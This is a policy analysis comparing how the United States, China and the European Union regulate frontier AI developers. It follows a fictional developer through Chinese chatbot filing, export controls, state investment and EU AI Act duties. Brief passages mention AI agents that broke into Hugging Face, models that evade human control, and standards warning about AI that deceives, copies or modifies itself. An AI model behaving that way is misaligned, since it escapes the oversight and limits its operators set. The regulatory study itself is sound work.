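The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws since 2025. Its AI Action Plan recommended directing federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and a president cannot repeal a state law. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states, including broadband money.

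Congress can override state law, and in its March 2026 framework the White House asked it to do so for existing and future state AI laws. CSIS found that no federal framework was in place by June 2026 and that the main proposals were still drafts. Hochul had already signed the RAISE Act within weeks of Trump's order. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July. He said Congress and the president ought to pass something similar, but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. In November Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to carry out SB 53.

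The administration's main complaint, that companies face a patchwork of rules, fits the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures better than it fits these three laws, which share most of their definitions. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states. Each state also lets a developer satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved, though Illinois requires equivalent outside audits as well. California also exempts a developer where SB 53 strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A federal agency could therefore relax some Californian duties without waiting for Congress.

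### One economy, two levels of government

California, New York and Illinois have made disclosure compulsory, while federal officials have used agreements, purchasing and, in June, an export licence. National economic institutions cannot by themselves explain this difference, because developers in San Francisco raise money in the same markets and hire from the same workforce whether a state or the federal government is regulating them.

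Legal powers explain part of it, because only the federal government controls exports and runs a military, whereas states have long policed unfair business and public nuisances. Political party may explain some of the rest, since all three governors who signed frontier laws are Democrats. But the Republican attorneys general of Iowa and Alabama moved against OpenAI before Bonta sued. The three laws also aren't independent evidence for any theory, because New York rewrote its law based on California's, and Illinois drew on both.

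A defender of the theory can reply that it predicts disclosure, litigation and testing by agreement in a liberal market economy. On this reading, both levels of government chose tools the theory predicts, with the export licence as the only exception. The failure or weakening of stricter proposals supports this. The kill switch proposal failed, two states dropped compulsory audits, and New York cut its penalties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Even the Illinois audit resembles the way companies already hire private accountants to check their books.

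The reply is persuasive about what American legislators rejected, but less helpful about why the federal government spent a year trying to remove state disclosure laws. If Congress eventually replaces those laws with a national transparency rule, as one of the drafts might, the dispute will have been mostly about who regulates. If Congress overrides them without replacing them, the outcome will be harder for the theory to explain.

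## China: filing before release and goals set by the state

A frontier developer in California can release a model on the day it publishes its safety report. In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first get the national internet regulator to approve it for an official register. The Chinese government also sets goals for the industry, and cities pay part of the cost when firms pursue them. Licensing and state-set goals both fit the theory's prediction for a state-led economy, but the Chinese procedure mainly checks a chatbot's output and has little to do with the weapons and uncontrollable systems that led Anderljung and colleagues to propose licensing.

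### Which services have to file

The register is older than Chinese chatbots. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces it to two earlier sets of rules, one from 2021 on recommendation algorithms, which pick the next post or video for each user, and another on synthetic media such as deepfakes.

The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) then extended the procedure to generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the measures do not define. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. However, DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide, notes that "public" is interpreted very broadly.

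Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, is a company in Shanghai with a general chatbot ready for launch. It didn't have to file anything to train the model or let its engineers use it at work. But people will ask the chatbot about politics, so it could influence public opinion. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, Tarn therefore has to file twice, once for the algorithm and once for the generative service. If Tarn had built its chatbot on another company's filed model, it could have completed a simpler registration with the regulator's Shanghai office instead.

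### The self-assessment

Tarn tests the chatbot itself, using a method from the national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine more are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, breaches of privacy and badly wrong answers in fields such as medicine.

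Tarn has to write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 on each political or discriminatory risk. It also needs 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The standard sets minimum sample sizes and pass marks.

| What Tarn checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions marked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers |
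| Whether the chatbot refuses forbidden questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers permitted questions | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Whether the training data are clean | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% by hand, 98% by software |

In a sample of 1,000 questions, the chatbot can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, but no more than 15 of the permitted ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions stops Tarn from passing by making the chatbot avoid politics altogether. Those questions have to cover China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, so Tarn must train the chatbot to discuss them in terms officials will accept.

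The standard is legally only a recommendation. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that regulators and companies still refer to such standards widely when they judge compliance. The standard's introduction lists filing among its uses. The drafting organisations include companies that have to pass the test, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Under the theory, this sort of bargaining over technical details would be expected in a coordinated economy like Germany's, so China does not fit neatly into one type.

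### Review, refusal and penalties

Tarn sends its application to the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It encloses the self-assessment, the test questions and a list of keywords for its filters. Under the standard, the list should have at least 10,000 keywords. The local office forwards the application to the national office for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.

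Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, estimates that the two rounds of review take three to six months. Beijing officials say one-on-one guidance for applicants has cut the city's average to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). That is much faster than an FDA drug review, but even two months could hurt a company whose competitors have already filed.

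The Chinese standard only partly resolves the question Guha and colleagues raise about updates. It requires a company to repeat its own assessment after an "important" update but does not define "important". The Cyberspace Administration of China's regular notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026. Either updates seldom lead to a change in a filing, or companies file new versions as new services.

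Refusals are harder to study because the Interim Measures give no grounds for refusing a filing, no deadline for a decision and no appeal procedure, and the regulator's notice counts only completed filings. By the end of 2025, China had more than 1,500 released large models but only 748 completed filings, according to a report carried by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). The difference does not show how many applications failed, since a company can release a model without offering the public a service that requires filing.

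If Tarn launched without filing, officials could punish it under broader laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, the Interim Measures let officials issue a warning or order corrections, and suspend the service if Tarn refuses or the case is serious. DLA Piper also lists blocking, blacklisting and suspension of business licences as possible consequences. If a service offered from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the measures provide for technical countermeasures, which in practice means blocking the service.

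In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those that lacked a filing. By July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 took down about 3,500 products, the law firm HSF Kramer reports. Neither total shows how many products lacked a filing, because both campaigns also covered offences such as spreading rumours.

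### Whether filing is a licence

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reported that the register grew from 64 services at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later. It added another 446 in 2025, which brought the total to 748, according to *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026). By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, and local offices had registered a further 955 applications that use filed models.

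ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* found that two leading experts on Chinese AI policy had reached essentially opposite conclusions about whether the filing procedure is mere registration or de facto licensing.

The legal wording suggests a registration system. Article 17 refers to filing "formalities", while Article 23 requires providers to obtain "administrative permits" where other laws demand them, so the drafters evidently distinguished between the two. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model AI law with licensing for high-risk activities, which suggests they do not think China already has such licensing. The review also looks lenient, because the regulator was completing more than two filings a day in autumn 2026.

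Under Guha and colleagues' test, however, the filing is a licence for public release, because Tarn cannot lawfully launch until it satisfies officials, who can keep it waiting. A high pass rate would not change this, since companies that expect a refusal can fix their chatbots first or never apply. "De facto licensing" is a less accurate term, because a binding rule requires the filing.

This supports the theory less than it might seem to, because a government that controls speech has its own reason to check chatbots before launch, whoever owns or finances the companies. The Interim Measures leave in place separate rules for news, film and television, and filing began with algorithms that choose what people read and watch. Either censorship or economic type could explain the rule, as in Tonev's comparison of China and the United States.

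### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

Tarn's model can break into common server software, but the self-assessment might not reveal this. The 31 listed risks do not explicitly include hacking, biological weapons or a model that evades human control. An official could treat instructions for a weapon as a danger to national security or to people's health, which are both on the list, but the standard does not require Tarn to ask its model for such instructions.

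In an earlier version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260) told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The committee also named malware and biological and chemical weapons as risks. It set no test questions or pass marks for any of them, so dropping the passage from the 2025 standard probably changed little in practice, though it did remove a starting point for a test of these risks.

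In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Most of the threats are practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. But the report also proposes limits on how independently agents may act and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI interprets as some concern about losing control. Draft ethical guidelines from the same committee list the weakening of human control among five main risks.

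China's research ethics rules apply earlier in development than its other AI rules. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures requiring companies, universities and institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. According to The Legal 500, these include highly autonomous AI for safety-critical uses and models with a strong influence on public opinion.

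Tarn might therefore need a review before training its next model, a stage that filing does not cover. But its own committee would do most of the reviewing, and supporting standards on risk assessment and review procedures have not yet been issued. The review is a weaker check than a development licence until officials show that they will stop a project.

### How a national goal reaches a company

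In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan. The core AI industry had already passed that value in 2025, when it was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, up more than 30 per cent in a year, according to a report carried by the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

The current programme, "AI Plus", focuses more on using AI throughout the economy than on the size of the industry. The State Council launched it in August 2025, aiming for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. Its goals along the way are better models, more data and computing power, skilled staff and a strong open-source community. According to HSF Kramer, the Communist Party cited AI Plus in October 2025 when it announced the approach of the 15th five-year plan, which covers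 2026 to 2030 and also aims for scientific and technological self-reliance.

Companies can do little with an aim as broad as an intelligent society, but lower levels of government make it more specific. According to a Merits & Tree bulletin, Heilongjiang and Hainan had each published an AI Plus plan by February 2026, with Hainan's covering 2026 to 2028.

Shanghai uses subsidies to support the state's AI goals. In its call for subsidy applications, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization says that the city is carrying out the national AI Plus strategy and its own plan. It offers separate vouchers to help pay for rented computing power, the use of other companies' models, and training data. The call concentrates on fields such as self-driving cars, robotics and AI for science, and on industries including finance, health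 care and city administration.

If Tarn rents chips to train a model for hospital robots, it can apply for a city voucher to cover part of the bill. A hospital supplier that pays to use a third-party model can also apply, so the vouchers create customers for developers as well as helping them train models. The vouchers cover purchases only from unaffiliated companies, presumably to stop corporate groups from claiming subsidies for trade between their own companies. Tarn doesn't have to apply. It could build a computer game instead and pay for the chips itself, though a game would have a weaker claim on the city's money.

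Buyers can also enforce the state's preferences. TC260's 2024 requirements limited companies to building their services on filed foundation models, and guidelines from July 2026 recommend that organisations deploying agents use filed models. Customers of a developer that sells only to businesses may therefore want it to file even where the Interim Measures do not require it. Tillipman described American procurement spreading official requirements to suppliers in much the same way.

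Standards link the state's goals to its rules. By September 2025 China had issued 30 national AI standards and was working on 84 more, covering chips, software and industrial uses as well as security. Developers that take part in this work gain some influence over what their future customers will ask for. Those customers include government departments, and in 2025 TC260 was drafting technical documents on large models for official use (Bird & Bird, *China TMT*, 2025).

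### Agents, companions and a general AI law

The CAC, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees economic planning, issued guidelines for AI agents on 8 May 2026. The guidelines call for agents to be safe and controllable, and identify 19 settings where the government wants them used, including scientific research and public services. They are guidance, so they do not add another approval before launch.

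TC260's July guidelines gave more detailed advice. Organisations should give an agent only the access it needs, keep it off the open internet, and have a person confirm its riskier actions. They should also keep a list of the agents they run. These precautions would limit the damage from an agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but the guidelines are voluntary and protect only the organisations that follow them.

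Binding rules on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as an artificial friend. Providers must watch for signs of dependence and extreme distress, and they may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The December 2025 draft covered a wider range of human-like services and required a person to take over a conversation when, for example, a user was thinking about suicide. The final text instead requires providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China concludes that the government removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale and strengthened protections for children. By the end of October, one human-like service had completed a filing.

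China still has no general AI law. In its legislative plan of May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, and the National Development and Reform Commission repeated the aim in July. The government has not published a draft, although three groups of legal scholars have written their own. The Nanjing group's text is only 13 pages and leaves most details to later regulations. Two articles in state media in April argued against a general law for now, one because conditions were "not ripe" and the other because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has put AI into a national statute for the first time, but only in general terms.

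### The draft export controls

China already restricted exports of some AI technologies, such as speech synthesis and personalised recommendations. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain free to export and says one of its aims is to prevent misuse.

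The draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Tarn would need permission to install such a model on servers in Singapore, but not to let a customer in Toronto chat with the same model running in Shanghai. The Chinese draft is narrower on this point than the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which restricted foreigners' remote use as well. It therefore avoids the question of whether remote use counts as an export.

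Technology already made public through an open-source release or a research paper would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. A developer publishing a new restricted model might therefore still need approval the first time, after which anyone could pass it on. This would suit a government that wants an open-source community under AI Plus without giving away its most sensitive technology. Developers are already affected to some extent, because they must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

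Great-power rivalry explains these controls at least as well as China's type of economy does, because they protect Chinese technology from rivals but do not restrict domestic launches.

### Central planning or competition

Chinese AI policy is much looser than central planning in the strict sense, in which the state decides what companies produce and supplies them with the means to produce it. The 2035 goal is too vague to serve as a production target, and Shanghai's vouchers let companies choose the project and supplier.

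A ministry would also find it hard to direct so many firms. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months, while the Chinese Academy of Engineering's page gives a national total of just over 6,000 AI enterprises. The two counts must use very different definitions, and most of the newcomers probably apply other companies' models. Developers can also raise money from investors. In July 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing developer, sold new shares in Hong Kong for about HK$31.4 billion, though some of the buyers may have been state funds.

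Local governments compete with one another. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) says that the city has 30 per cent of the country's filed models, and its one-on-one guidance for applicants helps to keep it ahead. In July 2026 Hangzhou and Xiamen were drafting rules to promote their AI industries, and Wuhan was consulting on support for AI agents. This competition fits Nölke's account of rival alliances between local officials and companies. A city that takes pride in its number of filings also has a reason to be lenient with applicants, which may be why the CAC makes the final decision.

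China's central government decides what a chatbot may say and can take a product off the market, and companies have few ways to contest either decision. It uses these powers freely against content but has so far been much more cautious about restricting what models can do. The evidence suggests that companies and cities lead in choosing which products to develop, while national goals make some choices cheaper than others. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Manus began without state backing, so they had less reason than most to follow those goals.

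## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Manus: Chinese firms that began without state backing

A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and private investors backed Moonshot AI and Manus, so the three companies are a test of how much influence a state has over developers it does not fund. There is no public sign that officials asked more of them in their early years than of any other company. The usual requirement for a public chatbot was to file it with the authorities. Officials took a much closer interest in the three companies once they had succeeded.

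### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, funded it through High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund, and long refused outside capital, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. He could therefore set DeepSeek's research goals without pleasing investors.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that made many people doubt whether American limits on chip exports were holding China back. State television showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang the same day, and in February he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders.

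The clearest report of an official request to DeepSeek came in August 2025, when the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the authorities had encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems training a model on Ascend, so it went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips to run the model. Angela Huyue Zhang (2026) writes in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that DeepSeek has since worked closely with Huawei on its V4 models and reportedly adapted them to run on Ascend. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to work with Huawei, since Washington could cut off its supply of Nvidia chips at any time.

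Since early 2026 officials have also restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In September officials began telling some executives in AI and chips that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. China had previously reserved such controls for university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies (정, 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*).

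DeepSeek began taking outside money in 2026 to pay for computing power and better staff benefits. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang led the first round himself, which kept him in control. DeepSeek never announced the round. Some of the first public evidence came from the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, which told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265 per cent. That price values DeepSeek at about 351 billion yuan.

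State-owned companies joined the second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity under Citic Securities in company registration records in November. The investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile put up about 7.7 per cent of the partnership's money, so its indirect stake is roughly:

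0.077 × 0.173 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 per cent

The Citic entity's stake is about the same size, and Tencent's is about 1.7 per cent. None of these investors holds enough shares to outvote Liang. But The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* counts some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the participants.

### Moonshot

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had also worked at Meta and Google, founded Moonshot in early 2023. Venture capitalists backed it, and it was valued at $20 billion by July 2026, when it released its Kimi K3 model, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI* (2026). Zhang lists Alibaba among Moonshot's reported investors and notes that Alibaba has bought some of its stakes in AI developers partly with credits for its cloud service. A start-up can thus become dependent on a better-connected company before it has much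 to do with the state.

Moonshot has also had some indirect public help. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes a cluster of developers in Beijing that benefits from policy support, talent and capital.

Moonshot's main weakness is its dependence on American chips. In early November 2026 it was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips in European data centres (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). American law limited the sale of such chips to China but did not yet stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. Days later Bloomberg reported on documents that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).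 At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would have covered 256 chips, which is few for a developer of Moonshot's size.

The United States then announced a rule against remote access. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to access Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two unnamed sources cited in The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The American rule has restricted Moonshot's research more directly than anything Beijing is known to have done.

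### The inquiry into leaked data

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of secretly passing their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers, a form of distillation. The CAC, China's internet regulator, was concerned that Chinese users' data might have reached an American company. It summoned all seven developers but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned staff at both. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* attributes this account to unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. By 22 September the CAC had not decided on any penalty.

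The choice of targets looks odd because Alibaba would have been the main suspect if the test were the number of exchanges. According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek and 3.4 million to Zhipu.

One of the reporters on the story gave a simpler explanation than favouritism: officials followed the examples in Anthropic's report. A regulator looking for leaks would reasonably start with one that somebody had already described. Anthropic, a competitor of all seven, chose those examples, so it may have unintentionally influenced a Chinese investigation.

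### Manus

Manus sells an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for users. It is not known for training frontier models, so its case is more about who may own Chinese AI technology than about model safety. The company behind Manus, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched the agent in March 2025 and became a Singapore company that summer, laying off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post story. Officials did not publicly object to the move.

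Chinese authorities objected after Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In January the commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with rules on foreign investment, technology transfer and export controls (Quartz, 2026). In March officials called the two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. Meta maintained that the deal was legal.

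On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. The one-sentence order did not mention Meta, according to *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Associated Press, published by OPB, 2026). *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (Geopolitechs) translates the order as referring to the "Manus project" rather than to a company. That wording may have helped officials avoid arguing about a firm registered in Singapore.

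The legal basis was China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, in force since 2021. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) writes that this was probably the first publicly reported use of the measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in AI. According to the American law firm O'Melveny, China had never before used them to undo a completed deal. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) called such a review "uncommon but highly significant".

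Officials could have used antitrust law or export controls instead, as Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes. An export case would probably have required them to identify restricted technology that had left the country. The security review required them only to conclude that foreign ownership was a danger, and they published no reasons.

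If the report about the founders is correct, the agency in Beijing could make an American company hand back a Singaporean one largely because it had power over the founders. By June, early investors including Tencent were preparing to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which relayed a story by The Information. In August, Manus announced that it would delete some users' data from the period under Meta. By 3 September it was operating independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

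DeepLearning.AI's *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders. In April the planning agency said it would scrutinize foreign, especially American, investment in AI companies much more closely. Bloomberg suggests that Beijing's controls could also lead specialists with global ambitions to leave China early in their careers.

### How a private developer comes under state influence

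Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, is a private Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad. A new American rule ends that access. The obvious alternative supplier is Huawei, so Tarn spends months rewriting its software for Huawei's Ascend chips. It also needs far more money, and a state-owned telephone company offers to invest.

The investor takes 1 per cent and cannot outvote Tarn's founder. But it may also be a large customer, and it gives officials a second source of information about what Tarn is building. Small shareholdings can carry special rights, such as a board seat. The stock-exchange filings on DeepSeek's first round do not specify whether the investors received any such rights.

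A state investment fund can have a wider purpose than a single shareholder. China launched its National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from its latest semiconductor fund. The new fund invests in everything from chip design to applications and aims to make China self-sufficient. If Tarn publishes a popular open model that works best on Ascend chips, other companies have a reason to buy those chips, which helps the fund's other investments. In June Zhang wrote that the fund was reportedly close to investing in DeepSeek, but Yicai Global's list of investors in the second round does not include it.

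Tarn could try to escape this by moving to Singapore or selling itself to a foreign company. Manus did both, and Beijing reversed the sale. Tarn's engineers might instead leave individually, but they would need permission to travel. Since 15 September 2026, State Council rules have also allowed officials to stop citizens from leaving China if they break the regulations on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Those who commit offences abroad can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. The reported restrictions on AI staff began months before these rules took effect, so officials seem to have acted ahead of the published law. The draft export controls would add a further check on technology that leaves China while its owners stay.

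### Platform state capitalism

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and S. Alex Yang of London Business School call this combination "platform state capitalism", because the government runs its innovation system much as a large technology company runs an app store. It attracts firms with subsidies and other incentives, regulates how they deal with one another, and makes it hard for them to leave. On this view, the state wants DeepSeek's products to fit with those of chipmakers and the rest of the industry, so it is naive to see investment in DeepSeek as simple support for a national champion.

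The comparison fits Manus well, since officials did not publicly object to the company's independence until Meta had bought it. It explains less well how these firms began, because DeepSeek did not need a subsidy to attract it. Another difference is that app developers can usually leave a platform without needing permission for their children to travel on holiday.

Zhang also warns that a government with shares in a developer has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to act against the company on safety, competition or content. The warning is about the United States, where the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other developers.

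State ownership could make regulators more lenient in China as well. At the second round's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, China Mobile's stake in DeepSeek is worth about 8 billion yuan, and a suspension of DeepSeek's services would cost China Mobile heavily. But the CAC reportedly opened its inquiry three months after the national fund's talks with DeepSeek became public, so the prospect of state ownership did not deter it. The outcome of the inquiry will be better evidence, now that state-owned companies have invested, though a mild outcome could also mean that the original accusation was weak.

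### Do the outsiders behave differently on safety?

The little evidence available suggests that they do not. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. It gave DeepSeek and Zhipu a D each and Alibaba Cloud a D minus, and did not cover Moonshot. Zhipu had promised more than DeepSeek by signing the international safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. DeepSeek was among 17 Chinese companies that made similar promises in China that December.

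These grades mainly measure what companies publish and do, so they can't show whose models are more dangerous. The regulator's notices don't help much either, because they list completed filings without scores. If Anthropic's accusations are accurate, Alibaba was also the largest violator, by volume, of another company's terms of use, so its good connections do not seem to have made it more careful.

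### Harder rules, or freedom until success?

The written rules on filing, foreign investment review and the new exit rules do not depend on a company's connections, so they do not support the prediction that officials would regulate a firm without champion status more harshly. Any difference in treatment must lie in how officials apply the rules.

| What officials did | To whom | Were better-connected firms affected? | Evidence |
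|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted foreign travel, from early 2026 | DeepSeek staff | Yes, Alibaba | Unnamed sources, through Bloomberg |
| Barred founders from leaving, from March 2026 | Manus | No reported ban at Alibaba or Zhipu | Unnamed sources, through Reuters |
| Ordered a sale undone, April 2026 | Manus | No comparable sale | Official notice |
| Focused a data inquiry, September 2026 | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Summoned, but not the focus | Unnamed sources, through The Information |

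Only the data inquiry shows officials treating outsiders differently from better-connected firms for similar conduct, and that difference may reflect which examples Anthropic chose. Manus was treated most harshly, but Beijing is very unlikely to have let Meta buy Zhipu either.

The opposite prediction, that an outsider has more freedom until it succeeds, fits better. DeepSeek turned down investors for years, and Manus moved its headquarters abroad without any public objection. Official meetings, travel limits and state shareholders all came later. DeepSeek has since gained signs of champion status. It helped draft the 2025 security standard for generative AI before the reported travel limits began, so it was no longer a complete outsider by then.

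DeepSeek may have lost its freedom for reasons other than its success, however. The travel limits also applied to Alibaba, which suggests that Beijing was protecting the whole industry against the United States and would have done so even if DeepSeek had not become famous. The three firms are also a biased sample, because unbacked Chinese developers that failed get little coverage. Some of those may have failed because officials delayed a filing or a city gave its computing vouchers to a competitor.

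Moonshot is considering a $5 billion share sale in Hong Kong with Western banks involved, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*. If Beijing allows the share sale after undoing the sale of Manus, it probably objects to foreign control of a developer rather than to foreign money.

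## European Union: mandated evaluation of mostly foreign models

The European Union, unlike the United States and China, mostly regulates frontier developers based elsewhere. Its best-known home developer, Mistral of France, trains smaller models than the American leaders. Under the EU's AI Act, every company that offers an advanced general-purpose model in the EU must evaluate it for serious dangers, wherever the company is based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no other jurisdiction in its sample with a binding duty of this kind.

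### What developers must do

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The legal definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* covers dangers that are specific to highly capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

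The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the label by showing that the model's abilities do not justify it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, is Canadian, and its model finishes training just above that line. Tarn must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the other duties of a foreign company in Tarn's position: appoint a representative in the EU, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red teaming. Publishing the weights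 would not exempt Tarn from any of this, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* applies the extra duties to open models too.

Tarn can still launch in March without anyone's approval, unless its tests reveal risks that it has to reduce first.

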